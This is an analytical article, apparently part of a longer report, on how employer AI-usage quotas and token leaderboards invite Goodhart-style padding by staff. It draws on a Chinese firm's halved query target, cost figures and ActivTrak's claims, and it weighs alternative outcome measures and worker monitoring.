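Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. If people use an AI assistant only when it helps them, a high number of queries suggests that it is useful. But if they need to make 200 queries to avoid a fine, they may make them even when the assistant doesn't help.

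At the Chinese company, 12% of active users' monthly totals were exactly 200 queries, and 95% were no higher than 220. People also left many of their queries until late in the month. Each workday in the first half accounted for about 3% of the month's total, compared with 7–8% for each of the last few workdays.

The researchers had the text of every query and used an AI model to sort them. 31% of the queries either repeated one that the same person had already sent that month or had nothing to do with work. Some repeats may have been honest attempts to get a better answer, but they were concentrated near the deadline. The true share of padding could also be higher, because the researchers counted only exact repeats and would have missed an old question with one word changed.

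A quota could lengthen the working day. If each query takes two minutes, 200 queries a month take 6 hours 40 minutes, or about 19 minutes per working day. In ActivTrak's data, this time would look like ordinary AI use. Sugue doesn't report whether any of the 467 companies in the October study had usage targets.

A fixed quota at least limits wasteful AI use, because staff gain nothing by exceeding it, whereas a ranking encourages them to keep using more to overtake colleagues. Agents make this worse because they can use up tokens all night, while a person can type only so many prompts in a day.

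Token counts can also reward carelessness. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to fix a bug and has it read the company's entire codebase, which is equivalent to 300,000 words, or about 400,000 tokens at three-quarters of a word per token. A colleague who knows where the problem is and gives the agent only the relevant 3,000 words uses about 4,000 tokens. On a leaderboard of token use, the first engineer looks like a far better user of AI.

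The costs add up quickly. Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain, gave the example of a company spending $200 a month on tokens for each of 20,000 developers, or $4 million a month in total. She said her clients' token costs had been doubling "almost every other month", according to ABC News. If that continued for a year, the company's monthly bill would rise to $256 million. Huang's figure of $250,000 a year for one engineer is about a hundred times the spending per developer in Wang's example. Osmonbekov cites an Axios report that one unnamed company accidentally spent $500 million on Claude in a month because it hadn't limited its employees' use.

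Pressure to use AI can also create work for colleagues. Shopify's chief executive, Toby Lütke, had told employees that embracing AI was "a baseline expectation". In September 2026 he complained that some were producing "slop grenades", AI-written emails and code that other people had to spend time reviewing. People who feel they must use AI have less reason to ask whether a particular email needs it, though Lütke's statements don't prove that the expectation caused the slop.

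### What happened when the company halved its target

In July 2025, the Chinese company's headquarters cut its requirement from 200 queries a month to 100 after branches complained that the old target took too much time. Some branches treated the memo announcing the change as a new rule and others as a guideline. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 switched in July and 15 were still enforcing the old target in December. The researchers could therefore compare the two targets in the same months.

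| Monthly result per employee | Effect of the lower target |
|---|---|
| All queries | 28.7 fewer |
| Repeated or off-task queries | 26.0 fewer |
| Other work-related queries | 2.7 fewer (could be chance) |
| Sales, for sales staff only | 7% higher |

About nine-tenths of the queries that disappeared were repeated or off-task. The number of queries rated most relevant to work rose by 11.5 a month. Even people who had tried the assistant before it was compulsory sent fewer filler queries, so the old target had been wasting willing users' time too.

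The sales result is less certain. It covers just over 500 salespeople in eight branches, and the margin of error puts the increase anywhere from about 1% to 13%. The increase is also surprisingly large for the time involved. At two minutes each, dropping 29 queries saves about an hour a month. If sales rise in proportion to working time, a 7% increase would require about 12 extra hours a month, or nearly 25 minutes for every query dropped.

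The timing of the queries might explain some of the difference. If salespeople usually close deals at the end of the month, an hour spent filling an AI quota then could lose them more sales than an hour earlier in the month. The researchers mention this possibility but couldn't test it.

The comparison also can't show whether a target of 100 was better than no target, because no branch dropped the requirement. But it suggests that an employer should start with a low target. Only 5% of active users exceeded the 200-query target by more than 10%, compared with 25% for the 100-query target. Query counts are therefore a better guide to who finds the tool useful when the target is lower.

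### ActivTrak's middle level

Farris (2026), ActivTrak's chief executive, proposed a different approach in August, arguing in *ActivTrak CEO* that the best level of AI use for most employees may lie between shallow use and full automation. Her evidence is the Lab's July analysis, which sorted people into stages of AI use. The share with "healthy utilization" peaked at 75% at stage 2, where people are supposed to use AI for drafting and routine tasks, and was about 5 percentage points lower at the deepest stage. She wants employers to coach the 27% of staff who use AI casually up to stage 2.

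Some of this is sensible. Farris doesn't want every employee to be an AI "super user", and she says the right level of use depends on the job and the company. She also criticises other models of AI maturity for measuring "how much, not how well".

But the same criticism applies to ActivTrak's stages, because the Lab assigned people to them by how often and how long they used AI. A manager who wants staff to reach stage 2 is setting a usage target. Employees could move towards it by opening ChatGPT every morning, whatever they did with it. The "sweet spot" of 7–10% of working hours in ActivTrak's March report is also a usage target.

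The evidence for the middle level of AI use is also a correlation, and people at different levels may have different jobs. The evidence concerns hours, not the amount or quality of work.

The Lab's sorting rule could explain some of the drop after stage 2, even if AI had no effect on anyone's hours. The rule made people with short days more likely to reach the deepest stage, and such people are also more likely to fall below four productive hours a day, the bottom of ActivTrak's "healthy" range. Chance is a less likely explanation, because with about 2,400 people at that stage, the standard error is only about one percentage point.

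Farris also argues that employers must choose the level of AI use carefully because the choice is hard to reverse. She reports that 82% of employees who adopted AI kept using it and that "almost no one who goes deep ever comes back". But in the figures Altemus published in July, only about 70% of people at the deepest stage were still there a quarter later. Farris may mean that the other 30% still used AI regularly. In that case, employers who push people to the deepest stage don't lock them into it, contrary to her warning.

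If adoption lasts, employers have a reason to set a short-lived target, because staff would keep using AI after the target ended. But the 82% figure is weak evidence that they would, because it doesn't separate people who chose to start from people whose employers made them. Those who start under threat of a fine may stop when the threat ends.

Farris's point about cost is more convincing. When ActivTrak's own bills from Anthropic rose, its operations team found that employees were routinely using the newest and most powerful model to rewrite customer emails. The company responded with a guide to which model suits each task. Wang described the same habit among Bain's clients. But this is a reason to manage which models people use, since switching the emails to a cheaper model would cut the bill without anyone using AI less.

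Farris concludes that employers need more visibility into how AI changes work. ActivTrak sells software that promises to provide it.

### What could employers measure instead?

Behavioural psychologists advise HR departments to decide which outcomes they want before choosing what to measure, according to Human Resources Director's *Amazon's failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026). For example, an insurer might want quick, correct decisions on claims, and could then test whether AI helps. However, results are harder to measure than AI use.

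**Output** is easiest to count when the units are alike. At the Chinese company, the researchers had individual results only for salespeople, about one in ten of the staff studied. Where units vary, people can raise their count by splitting up their work, as when an engineer submits one code change as three. Amazon's "normalised deployments" should be harder to inflate than token counts, because the code has to be released. But an engineer who releases excellent code without AI apparently gets no credit, so the measure is still partly a usage target.

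**Quality** usually needs an expert's judgement, preferably from someone who doesn't know whether the author used AI. If two lawyers each check 100 contracts and spend 15 minutes on each one, that takes 50 hours in total. Managers in Singapore find it hard to tell whose thinking is behind the work they assess, according to AsiaOne's *Performance appraisals* (2026). This matters a great deal for deciding whom to promote, but much less for deciding whether AI is worth paying for, because an expert can judge a contract without knowing who drafted it.

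**Errors** are often rare and may go unnoticed for months. Suppose an accounts department makes mistakes in 2% of its invoices and hopes AI will reduce this to 1.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, it would need to check about 10,800 invoices with AI and as many without. Error counts also rise when a team starts checking its work more carefully, which can make the team appear to have got worse.

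**Turnaround time** is simple to record, but people can improve it by doing the easy work first. If a claims handler settles eight easy claims in a day each and leaves two hard ones open, her average for settled claims is one day. If she also settles the hard ones, in 30 days each, her average rises to 6.8 days, even though she has done more work.

So Goodhart's law applies to results as well as to AI use. An employer can limit the damage by tracking two measures together, such as turnaround and errors, so that someone who rushes to improve one is likely to make the other worse. Results such as the number of paying customers are also generally harder to fake than AI use, which a salesperson can inflate by typing 50 pointless questions in an afternoon.

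Time saved is a poor alternative target, and Mimecast has good reason to leave it out of its grades, because employers would have to rely on what staff told them. Hale (2026), in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*, reported that employees were lying about how much AI had helped them. Rewarding staff for the time they say they saved would give them another reason to exaggerate.

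All of these measures also need a comparison group, because sales or turnaround can improve for reasons unrelated to AI. If the Chinese company had introduced its 200-query target in a randomly chosen half of its branches, it could have found out whether the target raised or lowered sales. A firm with one office and 30 staff can't run a useful test of this kind, so it will have to rely on its managers' judgement and on what larger employers find.

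### What do workers think of being monitored?

Counting AI use requires some form of monitoring. Almost all workers want a law that makes employers disclose AI monitoring, according to *Almost all workers want their employers to legally have to disclose AI* (Cawley, 2026), though they may not all object to the monitoring itself.

Employers often don't even explain what they expect. Half of the companies that added AI requirements to non-technical jobs never formally told their employees, according to a report covered in *'It basically underlies everything we do in HR'* (Dobson, 2026). An administrator can't meet a requirement she hasn't heard of, or argue that it makes no sense for her job.

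Disclosure alone may not reassure people. Amazon told staff that usage figures wouldn't affect their evaluations, but The Decoder quoted one employee who still described "so much pressure to use these tools". Hale also found that workers felt pressure to use AI even when it slowed them down. A promise about evaluations is hard to believe when managers can see the figures and the chief executive has said AI will shrink the workforce.

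Better measurement can also be more intrusive. An employer who only counts prompts learns little about a person, but can't tell useful work from padding. The researchers in Hong Kong could tell them apart only because they had the full text of what thousands of people had typed. An employee might ask an AI assistant how to deal with a difficult manager, or for help with a spreadsheet she is supposed to understand already. If she knows her employer reads the questions, she may stop asking them, and the company will lose some of the most useful practice that a target is meant to encourage.

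An employer could learn most of what it needs without reading everyone's prompts. The Chinese company halved its target because its branches complained, before headquarters had looked at any usage data. To measure padding, it could have used an anonymous random sample of 1,000 queries, which would have estimated the 31% share to within about three percentage points. To spot repeated questions, it would also have needed something like a code linking queries from the same unnamed person.
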